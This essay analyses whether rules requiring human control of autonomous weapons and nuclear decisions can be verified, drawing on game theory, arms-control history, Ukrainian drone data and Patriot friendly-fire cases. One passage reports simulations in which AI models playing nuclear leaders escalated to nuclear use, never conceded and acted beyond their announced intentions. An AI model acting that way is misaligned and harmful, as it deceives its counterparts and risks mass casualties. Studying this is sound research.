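The nuclear taboo works through people. A president has to order an attack and officers have to pass the order on, and any of them may refuse. Research described on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money found that American troops and veterans were about as likely as the general public to consider a nuclear attack on a populated area unlawful, and had even less trust than the public in the president's sole authority to launch. If a machine makes the decision, the scruples of the people it replaces no longer matter, and the taboo survives only if the machine has some equivalent to them.

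*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested this by having the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

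The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, which a random accident built into the simulation then escalated. Payne concludes that the models treated total annihilation as the limit, well above the first use of a nuclear weapon. Even GPT-5.2, the most restrained model, used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one.

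The scoring probably explains part of this. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game, so a player without moral scruples had good reason to escalate. The sample is also small, at twenty-one games, as Payne acknowledges.

Models were far more cautious in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which had no score to win. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, they chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The two studies are not directly comparable, because most of the models were different and each benchmark question stood alone. Together they suggest that models have learned some aversion to nuclear use, but that they abandon it when escalation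 is rewarded. The aversion is also inconsistent. For 24 per cent of the crisis questions, a model asked the same question five times chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

An AI that only advises could still weaken a leader's aversion to using nuclear weapons. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, some respondents at first saw only a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people. When the researchers added one that would kill 100,000, support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and many described the smaller strike as better. An AI that drafted a president's options could have a similar effect without breaking a rule that covers only the final decision.

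Payne's games also suggest that reputation can mislead. In one of them GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini, citing that record, expected a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose a broad nuclear campaign. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when stakes were low, but in most of its more dangerous moves it went further than announced. Its opponents could infer little from its reliability at low stakes about what it would do at high stakes, as Downs and Jones would have expected of states.

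### Signals that a cheat would not copy

A government that intends to comply may want to prove it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to do so. A state sinks costs when it spends money in advance that it cannot recover whatever it does later, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty only if it goes back on its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking.

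Sinking costs works badly as a signal for human-control rules. Suppose B complies if it believes A and breaches otherwise. An honest A with g = −0.2 gets 1 if B believes it and 0 if both breach, so it would pay up to 1 to be believed. A cheat with g = 0.5 would get 1.5 by breaching alone, so it would pay up to 1.5 and could match any plain expense the honest party would accept. To tell them apart, the expense has to be worth something to the honest party alone. If jam-resistant radio links cost 2 but save a state that relies on human operators 1.5, its net cost is 0.5. A cheat that has no use for the links would pay the full 2, which is more than the 1.5 it would get by breaching alone, so it is better off not imitating.

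Tying hands adds a penalty, P, for breaching. The cheat then gets 1.5 − P by breaching and 1 by complying, so it complies if P is above 0.5. But if the penalty applies only when the breach is exposed, and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, P has to be above 10.

Published doctrine is the easiest commitment to copy, because a party that secretly breaks the rule loses little by publishing one unless someone exposes the breach. The wording may not even require a person to be involved. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Sauer points out that in some circumstances the appropriate level might be none.

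Domestic law binds some governments much more than others. Where courts are independent and the legislature controls the budget, officials who run an illegal programme risk prosecution and have to hide it from auditors and lawmakers. An autocrat can pass the same law at almost no risk. A law is therefore better evidence of intent when a democracy passes it, provided that rival states believe its courts would act. It is weaker evidence if it only declares a policy or exempts secret programmes.

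A state could also build weapons that cannot work without a link to a human operator. It might leave out the computer that recognises targets, or fit a firing circuit that needs a code from the operator, like the coded locks on nuclear warheads. This is a sacrifice because an enemy can jam the link or use it to locate the weapon, and waiting for a command takes time. It is also the only one of these commitments that does not depend on breaches being exposed. If converting the weapons would cost 0.6 per period and the gain from breaching is 0.5, the state has no reason to convert them even if nobody would know.

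A determined cheat could still get round it by letting an algorithm at the base answer the weapon's requests, as Ford described, or by displaying these weapons while keeping a different fleet elsewhere.

Hand-tying can also favour automation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. A state that wanted this advantage would have to advertise the system, so it would be breaking the rule openly.

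A weapon that depends on a human link reassures a rival only if the rival knows how it works. The owner would have to reveal the weapon's circuits and radio link, and an enemy would need the same details to jam it.

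## Whether rivals can afford to let each other look

Rivals could end much of their suspicion by opening their bases, factories and software to each other, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons can usually also tell how to attack it. They think fear of secret cheating is only part of the reason, since an honest state could admit enough inspectors to make cheating obvious.

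An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather attack than keep it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also reveals too much to be safe, the parties can't reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

### When a deal needs no inspections

In the model, B can arm and A watches. A rewards B for holding back by giving it a better settlement of whatever they are disputing. If A catches B trying to arm, the reward stops and they return to what they would have done without a deal, such as racing or fighting. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

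δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the discount factor, as before.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A's own intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a race or a war. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward.
- k is what an attempt costs B.
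- W is the value of B's future once it has armed.
- V is the value of B's future if A catches it and the deal ends.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating for one period, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 6, the right side is 0.47 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least about 0.16 for the deal to hold. If W − V is instead below about 3.05, the deal holds even when τ is zero.

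In the repeated game described earlier, any positive temptation was enough to make a party breach if its rivals would never learn of it. Coe and Vaynman get a different result because they assume that A sees at once when B has succeeded in arming, even if A missed every earlier sign. Success therefore ends the reward too, which is why λ appears on the left. They justify this assumption by pointing out that a newly armed state wants its rival to know, since it can then demand more.

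### If success stays hidden

A state that has secretly automated its drones may prefer to save the surprise for a war. Suppose that B benefits from its new weapons without A knowing, and that A keeps paying the reward until it detects something. A's chance of detecting an attempt is τ whether or not the attempt succeeds. The condition for a deal then becomes

δτS ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

Without detection, the deal now holds only if W − V is about 1.05 or less, in which case arming would not be worthwhile anyway. If W − V = 3, A now needs a detection chance of about 10 per cent, whereas before it needed none.

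Human-control rules usually bind both sides, which makes detection more important still. In an online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. The same saving, S, then has to reward both of them. With W − V = 6 for each side, a deal requires these chances of detection per period:

| | Success is visible | Success stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
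| **One side can arm** | 16% | 25% |
| **Both sides can arm** | 44% | 49% |

A breach can also succeed too quickly for any punishment to deter it. If λ were 0.4 instead of 0.1 in the original example, B would expect to gain 2.18 by cheating and could lose at most 1.9, so even certain detection would not deter B. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short and that little arming can happen in each. That is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but a state could test an autonomous mode in a laboratory for years and then install it on a whole fleet in one night. Inspectors who visited every month might find the new software only after the war had started.

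### What inspections cost the side that opens its doors

Inspections raise τ, but they may also raise what A would get by fighting. With δ = 0.95, everything in dispute is worth 20 over time. Suppose W is 11, and fighting would give A 13, give B 5 and destroy the other 2. B could always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth about 5.5 to it. The deal has to give B at least that much, so A can get at most about 14.5 from it. If the inspectors learn enough about B's weak points to make an attack worth 15 to A, A will attack. B can foresee this, so it will refuse to let them in.

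Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger a deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by arming. If monitoring were perfect, A would notice a breach at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal. The deal would weaken neither side and would save both the cost of the race. This result also depends on short periods, so it is least convincing for software that a state can switch over faster than its rival can react.

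In the same model, an honest state may refuse inspections because of what the inspectors might learn by accident. A rival that does not understand this risk sees the refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm this from outside, because Iraq had successfully hidden much of its earlier work. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons, and to the Special Security Office, which hid the programmes. But this access could also have helped the United States, which was trying to have Saddam overthrown. He lived in the palaces, the same office protected him from assassination, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

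On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections posed this risk. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman take much of this account from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. The account is strong evidence that fear of espionage can make a state that has disarmed look guilty. They also claim that without this fear Iraq would have accepted any inspection and so avoided the war. That is less convincing, because Iraq wanted to keep the option of rearming, and Washington might still have wanted to remove Saddam even if it had been satisfied about the weapons.

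The period between the world wars allows a better comparison, because the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapon. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without any inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new battleship and notice any large excess in tonnage, though spies could miss a small one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch from outside, since a country could quickly call up trained conscripts or turn airliners into bombers. Inspections could work, as Allied inspectors had shown by monitoring both in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept them for itself. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that if inspectors revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's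 promise to defend it. The Americans worried that Japan would learn how weakly they were defending the Philippines.

The great powers limited only the weapons they could watch without inspectors, as the model predicts. Warships differ from armies in other ways, such as their enormous cost, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of secrecy. It does show that inspections carry dangers beyond the risk of attack, because Britain also feared what an ally would see.

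The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Washington had demanded inspections for the freeze, although its own officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to spy satellites. Each side could use them to count the other's launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

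The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more difficult, because satellites could lose track of missiles that moved around on vehicles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, and the CIA suggested having no inspections. Soviet political leaders had concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. The two sides eventually agreed on limited inspections and concluded the treaty in 1987. At one Soviet factory, an X-ray sensor at the exit measured part of each missile inside its container, so inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without learning other details of the SS-25.

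But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, and he wanted better relations for many other reasons. The sensor made an agreement easier to reach, but nobody can tell whether the previous Soviet leadership would have accepted it.

Governments also propose inspections as a bargaining tactic. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have allowed at home, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Refusing inspections is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and demanding them is weak evidence that a government would accept them, so neither helps a rival much in judging whether a human-control rule is safe to sign.

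The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered in some very large arms races. But three settings are too few to show how often it was the main obstacle.

### Where human-control software fits

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector might learn. Some technologies changed category over time.

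| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals possible with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, space weapons since 1970: almost no deals |

Nuclear power stations and bomb programmes can use the same enrichment plants, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because the plants are separate from most other activities and reveal little about tanks or aircraft. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about many other military and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

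Vaynman and Volpe give more weight than Coe and Vaynman to changes in the rockets when explaining the success of SALT I. By about 1970, both countries were putting military missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from separate, well-known sites, which made the two easy to tell apart. Satellites were improving at the same time, so this case alone doesn't show which change mattered more. This matters for human-control rules because better sensors may not help if the permitted and forbidden versions of a weapon look the same.

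Software that decides whether to wait for a human command probably belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe left components and enabling technologies out of their data, and they studied the difference between military and civilian uses, whereas a human-control rule has to separate two military uses. Checking compliance with such a rule is at least as hard, though, because code that selects targets may share a computer with code for navigation, communication and resisting jamming, and an enemy could exploit all of it. Vaynman and Volpe expect international limits on military AI to fail for these reasons, even after states understand better what AI can do.

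Inspecting nuclear command software could be dangerous, even though its few uses should make inspections safer. An enemy would want to disable this system more than any other, so an inspector could do great damage even without learning anything about other forces. In the United States, the system also connects to many ordinary networks, as Shanahan described.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies and give up on limiting what they possess. A human-control rule for attacks already regulates use, and Altmann's recordings would provide evidence of how an attack was carried out without exposing the code. But the victim can respond only after the harm is done.

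### When the time to respond runs out

An agreement can also become harder to keep while both sides comply with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their most advanced AI. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind the leader and that both keep adding chips during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later a country secretly resumes development, the more computing power it has. If the follower resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the still-paused leader. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme within that time.

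In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but only 1 if the rival does. Breaking the pause is therefore no better than complying if the chance of discovery in time is at least about 32 per cent. When there is less time to respond, reaching that 32 per cent requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Under these assumptions, monitoring becomes too expensive when the time available to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

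The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research | 25.5 |
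| The countries are equally advanced and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, it would end before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies, but this does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values the two countries place on survival and control, and chooses the monitoring cost for illustration too. The model also treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full pause while the follower cheated from the first day would still finish ahead, in month 39.6. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if it could exploit its temporary lead. A 32 per cent chance of discovery deters a country that weighs its payoffs as the model assumes. But any breach that did occur would still succeed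 about 68 per cent of the time, and a government that feared losing everything would want a much higher chance of discovery.

The threat to restart may not be credible either. If Gan replaces the mild risks in the game with those from the underlying scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather tolerate the follower's cheating than race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4.

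Gan counts the expense of monitoring but not the military secrets it might reveal. Including that risk would give rivals more reason to resist each increase in monitoring. Because the need for monitoring is greatest late in the pause, cooperation would probably end sooner.

The mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers, and it applies to weapons too. A rule that requires a human operator for every drone attack lets both sides keep buying drones and faster onboard computers. Ten years later, the same software update would convert a much larger and more capable force to attack without human operators. Neither side would have broken the rule, but each would have more to fear from a breach by the other and less time to respond.

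### Ways to reveal less

The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked because it revealed one fact and little else. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, discusses a similar idea for AI, in which chips would use cryptography to report how much computing they had done without disclosing what a laboratory was training. He cautions that even brief reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and records of power use. AI makes such inferences easier, so a country may share less as its rival's analysts improve. The rival then has more doubts and demands more access.

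Trials could test whether these methods reduce the trade-off. Testers could run several systems, some of which secretly broke the rule, and measure how many the inspectors caught and how soon. A second team could try to learn as much as possible from the same data about anything other than compliance. A method would help if inspectors using it caught most breaches in time for a response and the second team learned little of military value, even after repeated inspections. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a state's intelligence services.

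Reports on computing power can help check limits on training large AI models, because training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. They would not reveal whether a drone waits for its operator. The nearest equivalent for drones would be a chip that proves the drone is running an approved program. If the owner could not tamper with it, the chip could expose a secret update without revealing the code to inspectors. It would not expose the evasion Ford described, in which an algorithm at the base answers the drone's requests in place of the operator.

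## How much military advantage full autonomy confers

The temptation to break a human-control rule, g, depends on how much better a weapon with nobody in charge performs than the best weapon the rule permits. If the rule lets software steer a drone into a target that a person has chosen, better steering gives nobody a reason to break it. Claims about the value of autonomous weapons, however, usually compare them with weapons that have no AI.

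| | What the person does | Does the weapon wait for a person? | When does it need a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote control** | Steers until impact | Throughout | Until impact |
| **Human approval with machine guidance** | Chooses the target, then lets software finish the attack | Before each attack | Until the person has chosen |
| **Human veto** | Watches and can stop an attack | No | For as long as the veto has to work |
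| **No human** | Launches the weapon | No | Never after launch |

A weapon that a human can veto reacts as fast as one with no human involved, so a rule that requires only a veto gives militaries hardly any speed advantage to gain by breaking it. They can still be strongly tempted to break it where the enemy jams radio signals, because nobody can veto an attack without a link to the weapon. A rule that requires human approval for every attack creates both the temptation to gain speed and the temptation to keep attacking when signals are jammed.

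### Hit rates in Ukraine

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a unit needs 6.7 drones per hit on average at a 15 per cent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

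These numbers come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who did not test the two kinds of drone against the same targets. A hit could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Other reports suggest a smaller improvement. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their piloted drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. The official's figure of 80 per cent for AI drones was a forecast.

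Results in combat have also fallen short of results in tests. The TFL-1, a guidance module that costs under $100, hit in all ten of its trial launches. A brigade that bought it reported a success rate of about 50 per cent in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. With so few uses, the true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 per cent. The "over 70%" figure often quoted for the Bumblebee, a drone from a company backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that front-line commanders had mixed results with AI drones and that human pilots remained better.

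In nearly all these cases a person still chose the target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a typical attack. Russian jamming had stopped two piloted drones from reaching a warehouse that a Russian drone team was using. A Ukrainian pilot and navigator then flew a Bumblebee towards it, checked the building against a map, agreed that it was the target and flipped a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the wall, so leaving the decision to the crew did not make the attack less effective.

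This suggests that most of the measured gain comes from machine guidance and would remain if a rule required human approval. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, even a perfect weapon could add only another 25 percentage points. Removing the person would not in itself improve a drone's aim at a target it has already locked on to.

Full autonomy adds the ability to attack targets that nobody could see before the drone lost its link to the pilot. One module described by The New York Times could take control 400 metres from the target in its early versions and 2,000 metres away by summer 2025. Beyond that distance, a drone that has lost its pilot must find something to attack by itself. A Ukrainian developer told New Scientist about an experiment of this sort near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators on entering an area, then searched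 it and chose what to attack. Troops later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there, according to the Ukrainian news report *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026). The account gives no hit rate, and Ukraine has not widely adopted the method.

Russia appears to be moving the same way. A Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and analysis of the wreckage showed that it had chosen its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software inside the drone. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) says that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. This evidence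 does not show how many more military targets such drones hit than drones whose targets are chosen by a human.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone strikes on its own or a person still makes the decision. Ukraine's Hornet drone can reportedly fly itself and identify targets over Russian-held territory, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* could not establish what part AI played in the decision to strike, and the manufacturer would not comment. A high success rate for the Hornet would therefore be weak evidence of the value of removing the person.

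### What jamming makes necessary

The best argument for letting drones act alone is that jamming can cut them off from their pilots. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what looked like a tank, would have been impossible without AI-assisted targeting. But this strike too used AI for guidance with a pilot involved, and armies have found several other ways round jamming.

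One way to resist jamming without full autonomy is to replace the radio with a cable. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine both had trouble developing drones with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to mass-producing drones that trail a fibre-optic line. An enemy cannot jam the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia has also fitted long-range drones with mesh radios, which pass signals from one drone to the next. Drones that once flew to fixed coordinates can now send back video as they approach a building in Kyiv.

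Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines in 2026 relied on better communication links as well as AI. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 40 per cent more strikes on fuel tankers in May than in April. According to InternetUA's *Нове покоління українських дронів змінило хід війни* (2026), experts credited shared command software, Starlink satellite connections and attacks that opened gaps in Russian air defences. The drones also had autonomous guidance, and the figures do not show how much of the increase came from guidance and how much from the links. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, wrote that the results still came "down to the pilots".

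Software can also handle navigation while a person still makes the decision to attack. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones that compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images when satellite navigation fails. If a person selected a refinery as the target before launch, the drone can fly the whole way without a communications link and still comply with a rule that requires human approval of the target.

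These alternatives reduce g. Suppose that 100 drones enter a jammed area. Operators choose targets for 60 of them before the links fail, and cables or relays keep another 25 connected. The other 15 have to search alone, and a third of them find and hit a worthwhile target. Full autonomy then adds 5 hits. A general who compared full autonomy with radio-controlled drones that crash when jammed would think it added far more. The gain would rise if the enemy learned to cut cables and shoot down relays, or if the best targets lay deep inside the jammed area.

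### How much a few seconds matter

A defender who waits for a person to decide can fail to stop an incoming missile. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves at a range of about 28 kilometres. If the missile travels at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 92 seconds before impact. At 900 metres per second, it has about 31. A ten-second decision takes about a ninth of the time in the slower case and a third in the faster one, and the ship also needs time to launch its own missile and perhaps try again.

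Ground crews facing ballistic missiles are also short of time. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes and its longer-range Al Hussein for six to seven, according to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Crews had only part of that time to respond, because the radar first had to find the missile and calculate where it would land. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on the American Patriot system for more than 35 years, concludes in *Patriot Wars* that such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly.

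Machine speed seems an obvious advantage in air combat. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, and each fight was between two aircraft using only guns. In September 2023 an AI flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA did not publish who won.

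These trials compared a machine's flying with a person's. They did not test whether a person should approve the shot, and an aircraft could fly itself but still need a person's approval to fire. In flights of a Swedish Gripen fighter in 2025, software from the company Helsing manoeuvred the aircraft for combat at long range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. At that range, taking a second or two to decide may matter little. In a gunfight, where a target may stay in the sights for less than a second, requiring approval for each burst would remove much of the machine's advantage.

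### Fewer operators and less training

CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. This is a large gain for an army that is short of people, but it comes mostly from no longer needing a skilled pilot to steer. Someone with a day's training can still choose the target, although learning to recognise a lawful one may take longer than learning to fly the drone.

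Removing human approval gives an army a larger advantage when many drones need decisions at once. Suppose each drone flies for 20 minutes and needs one approval, which takes 30 seconds. If requests were evenly spaced, one person could handle 40 drones. But if all 40 drones found targets in the same minute, the last would wait 20 minutes, and the army would need 20 people to answer every request within that minute. The temptation to remove human approval is therefore greatest in massed attacks and in defence against them, and an army could reduce it by training more people to approve.

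Field trials suggest that one person can direct a large group of robots. In DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, a single commander supervised more than 100 air and ground robots in an urban exercise. The roboticist Julie Adams and colleagues estimated that the commander was overloaded only about 3 per cent of the time. The exercise involved no live weapons, though, and directing a swarm's movements takes less attention than judging every target.

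Operational swarms were much less advanced in 2025, when CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's arms industry claimed that Russian operators had combat-tested AI that let them switch between several drones while the others cruised until needed. This would let each operator handle more drones while staying in charge of each attack.

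### Mistakes and friendly fire

A person who slows down a weapon may also stop it from hitting the wrong target. The Patriot air-defence system provides unusually good evidence of how valuable that is, because it has both a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews relied heavily on the system's automatic mode. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The other two of its 11 engagements shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew.

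Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false targets as there were real ones. In fact it made about one fatal mistake in 20,000 sorties, but there were so few enemy missiles that friendly fire was still a large share of its engagements. A hit rate measured on a test range full of enemy targets would not have revealed this problem.

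After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire until a person made them ready. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to ready only as a precaution, unaware or forgetting that the batteries were still in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once, and its missile hit the F-18.

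The Air Force then forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission. Hawley says this effectively disabled the system, since permission would often have come too late. No more Iraqi missiles arrived, so nobody learned how many would have got through. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control of the batteries, which a commander could do without waiting for a distant headquarters.

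Automation was not the only cause. The Board also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that batteries had little information from other radars. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot accidents to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to explain the Tornado's loss. Better software would make both modes safer and leave fewer mistakes for a person to prevent.

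The number of mistaken shots a commander should accept depends on how many people a missile would kill if it got through. The MIT slides put that figure in the thousands, and the deaths from hitting a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. If a missile that gets through would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds about 1 per cent. If the missile would kill only 10, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. Fear of chemical warheads made automatic fire look sensible in 2003, but the same setting would be reckless against weak conventional missiles when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

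People make these mistakes too. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* names a crewed fighter as the suspect, while New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that most suspicion fell on a Patriot battery. Until investigators settle the cause, the case supports neither side. The relevant loss from removing a person is the number of wrong attacks they would have stopped, minus any they would have added.

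### Deceiving the machine

An enemy can study how a weapon recognises targets and exploit it. Paul Scharre describes a small test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers had trained a robot to detect people walking, and eight US marines then tried to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, though a human guard would have noticed the two under the box, who were giggling.

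Evidence from combat is mixed. CSIS found that AI can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, if developers keep updating it with new data. But in footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then veered away at the last minute, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* also repeats an anecdote from an executive in Ukraine's drone industry about a jammed autonomous machine gun that fired indiscriminately.

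Removing the pilot to defeat jamming may thus lead an enemy to attack the camera instead. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper that urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions where AI is most fragile. When a drone searches a jammed area, no operator can help it identify an unfamiliar object or call it back.

### War games on speed and escalation

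*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to comparing weapons with and without a human operator. In this wargame from RAND, an American research institute, players fought company-sized ground battles between American and Russian forces. Remotely controlled combat vehicles had clear disadvantages against both autonomous and crewed ones, and the players often used them as bait.

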